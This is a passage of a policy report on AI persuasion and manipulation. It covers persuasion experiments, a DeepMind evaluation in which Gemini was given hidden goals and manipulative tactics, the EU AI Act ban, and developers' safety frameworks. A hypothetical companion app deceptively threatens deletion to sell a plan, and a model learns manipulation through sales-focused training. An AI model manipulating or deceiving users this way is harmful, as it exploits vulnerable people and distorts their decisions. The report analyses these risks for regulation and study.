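The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Another study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.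 The conversations' effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a test that only asks people for their opinions could miss a model that is good at getting them to act.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The earlier *Science* study found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so the two results are compatible with steady fading.

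A small lasting effect could still matter in a close election, but a shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale does not mean that 1.9% of voters switched sides. The participants were also paid volunteers, and in the 2026 study they stayed for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would debate a campaign's chatbot for that long, but people already talk to general assistants and companion apps for much longer. A chatbot that returned to the same subject every evening might keep renewing its effect, but these experiments did not test that.

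### Separating manipulation from persuasion

All of these experiments measured persuasion, and much of it was legitimate argument. A health service could use the same methods to encourage vaccination. A rule on harmful manipulation needs some way to distinguish it from legitimate argument.

Google DeepMind's researchers have made the most detailed attempt so far to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaving them free to weigh both. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses fear to push someone into a harmful health decision, which it could do without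 lying.

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive, without suggesting tactics. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, in some tasks by committing money.

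The team counted how often the model used manipulative tactics and measured how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour. More frequent use of the tactics did not consistently go with larger changes. Regulators therefore can't rely on counting tactics in transcripts, which a computer can do cheaply, as a substitute for slow and expensive trials with thousands of people. The results also differed between countries and subjects, and the model was least effective on health. A developer could therefore pass a test about vitamins in Britain and learn little about how well its model could manipulate investors in India.

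Even this study can't fully separate the two kinds of influence, because its measure of success includes any change of mind, whether a trick or a good argument caused it. Ethics rules also prevent researchers from seriously harming participants, so they can't test for serious harm, the most important outcome, as directly as they can test hacking by letting a model attack a practice network.

### Why the category is hard to write into a rule

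The experts have not agreed on a threshold, and the experimental results depend heavily on the comparison. In the 2026 study, frontier models moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did and about 5 points further than elite debaters did. When the models were slowed down, they did no better than coached elite debaters. After most of a year, the models' effect was less than 2 points. A rule covering models "more persuasive than a human expert" would include these models, but a developer could escape it by limiting the length and speed of their messages. That limit might be a sensible safeguard for a political chatbot, but it would be a strange basis for deciding whether the underlying model is dangerous, since anyone with access to the weights could remove it.

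Harm from persuasion is also spread over many people. If a chatbot talked 2 million people into spending $40 each on a useless supplement, they would lose $80 million in total, but few would complain, and the sum would be far below the $1 billion threshold in California's law. Harm to an election is even harder to establish, because nobody can identify the voters who would have chosen differently. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

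Rules on hacking and weapons can rely on existing crimes to define what is harmful. Some persuasion, such as fraud and threats, is illegal, but most is lawful, including much that is one-sided, emotional or exaggerated. *Recital 29* (2024), in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, states that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

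### Free speech and the federal risk framework

In the United States, the strongest legal objection comes from the First Amendment, which protects political argument more strongly than almost any other kind of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. A law that capped how persuasive a chatbot could be about immigration would probably fail in court. Even if judges decided that a model's output was not protected speech, the First Amendment would still protect the right of a campaign using the model to speak and the right of voters to listen.

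The objection is weaker against a duty to test, because measuring how far a model changes people's views and reporting the result to a government agency doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Companies might still challenge such a duty as compelled speech. Officials would also have to choose which opinions to test, which could let them target views they dislike. Testing equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing positions, as the *Science* study tried to do, could reduce that risk. Fraud has no comparable protection, so a rule about scams would be much easier to defend than one about elections.

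The Trump administration has treated AI persuasion and manipulation mainly as a question of censorship. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends, in a part about protecting free speech, that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so the change does not relieve companies of any duty, but it removes a federal prompt to look for misinformation and signals to agency staff that work on it is unwelcome.

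Manipulation differs from misinformation because a model can manipulate people with true statements. Even if an administration wanted officials to stay out of disputes about truth, it could have CAISI test whether models exploit elderly users' fears to sell them investments. The Action Plan doesn't propose this. It does ask CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, so the administration accepts that a model's influence on opinion can be a government concern when the influence is foreign.

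### The EU's ban and the EU's duty to assess

European law deals with manipulation both through the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act and through the code of practice.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions that a case must meet together:

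- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

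The original proposal for the EU AI Act's ban covered only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques, and that the final text also covers unintended distortion of behaviour. National authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

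A hypothetical companion app has 300,000 users in Europe and is built on a large developer's model. A man who talks to his companion every night reads a false claim that it will be deleted on Friday unless he buys a "memory plan", and he pays.

The app is on the market, which meets the first condition. The false threat of deletion is a deceptive technique, whereas an honest description of the memory plan would not be. To establish the third condition, an authority would have to show that the user probably would not have paid without the threat. It could do so by comparing sales to users who saw the threat with sales to users who saw only the price.

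The case would probably depend on the fourth condition, significant harm. A €10 plan is a small loss, but significant harm is much easier to show if the companion repeats the trick until he has spent €8,000 of borrowed money. The article doesn't specify a threshold between these amounts, and *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) criticises "significant harm" as ambiguous. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. That ban might apply if the man were very old or poor, but loneliness alone is not obviously enough.

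The €10 version could still be illegal. The Commission's guidelines stress that a practice outside Article 5 may break other EU laws, and consumer law already restricts misleading sales tactics. Leaving such cases to other laws is reasonable, since a ban with fines of 7% of turnover would be a heavy response to one misleading subscription offer.

The code makes the model's developer responsible and requires it to act before release. The developer must assess the risk of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers being manipulated, and one app selling memory plans probably falls short of that. If the developer found that its model readily invents such threats whenever it is told to increase sales, that would matter more, because hundreds of companies could build on the same model. The developer might then train the model to refuse, forbid the practice in its terms of use, or watch for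 it after release.

| Version of the example | Article 5(1)(a) | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Companion accurately describes a paid plan | Not banned | Outside the specified risk |
| Companion falsely threatens deletion; user loses €10 | Probably not banned, because the harm is small | Probably too small |
| Same threat, repeated until the user is deep in debt | Probably banned | One case is too small, but the model's willingness to do it is relevant |
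| Many apps on one model deceive millions of voters | Uncertain, because someone must show significant harm | Clearly within the specified risk |

Article 5 therefore suits cases of serious injury to an identifiable person, and it can lead directly to a penalty. The code suits mass influence, in which no single victim loses much, but it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither is as well suited to moderate harm to a moderate number of people, which may describe most of what manipulative apps will do. China's measures on human-like AI would apply to the companion in every row except perhaps the last, because they depend on the kind of service and don't require proof of significant harm.

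It is also unclear how the ban applies to systems that learn manipulative tactics in training. Suppose the company never wrote the threat of deletion, but trained the companion to maximise sales and the model learned the tactic itself. The company could argue that the technique was not "purposefully" manipulative, but would find it harder to deny that it was deceptive. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should also build in safeguards against manipulation that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so not knowing what the training had produced would be a weak defence.

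### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers have reached different conclusions about whether to treat persuasion as a dangerous capability alongside weapons and hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the company's safety framework, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The company removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to deal with these risks through its rules for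 model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had dropped persuasion entirely and had not even kept it on the list of capabilities for further research.

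OpenAI's criteria do explain the decision, since a manipulated election might cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss. A definition of severe harm can therefore exclude some risks before anyone assesses them. The later finding that changed opinions mostly fade supports OpenAI's view that the harm isn't permanent, but an election result stands for years after voters' opinions return to what they were. Persuading a general or a finance minister could also do damage on the scale OpenAI requires.

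In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new "critical capability level", its term for a level of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed a new set of tests for it. The company's reason, according to King, is that as models get better at natural conversation, developers need to know how those conversations affect people.

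Google DeepMind still labels the level exploratory, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) gives no number for how much change is "substantial". The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a manipulative model's weights, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had used a similar argument to leave the category out, so the two companies agree more about the nature of the danger than their lists suggest.

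European rules have since led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian law and the EU's code. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples of manipulation. OpenAI still bases its own policy on the older framework, which did not list manipulation as of April 2025.

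The new document sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is partly right for influence operations, because a test of one model in one conversation cannot reveal a network of 500 fake accounts, but the company that runs the model can see those accounts operating. However, monitoring starts only after release, and it does not help with open models that people run on their own computers.

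The code requires measurable tiers for all four of its risks, but the published document does not meet that requirement for manipulation. The document is only a summary, so the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. Google DeepMind, which also follows the code through its parent company, has shown that a developer can run large human trials on a new model. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that testing is impractical, though the AI Office would still have to decide what result should stop a release.
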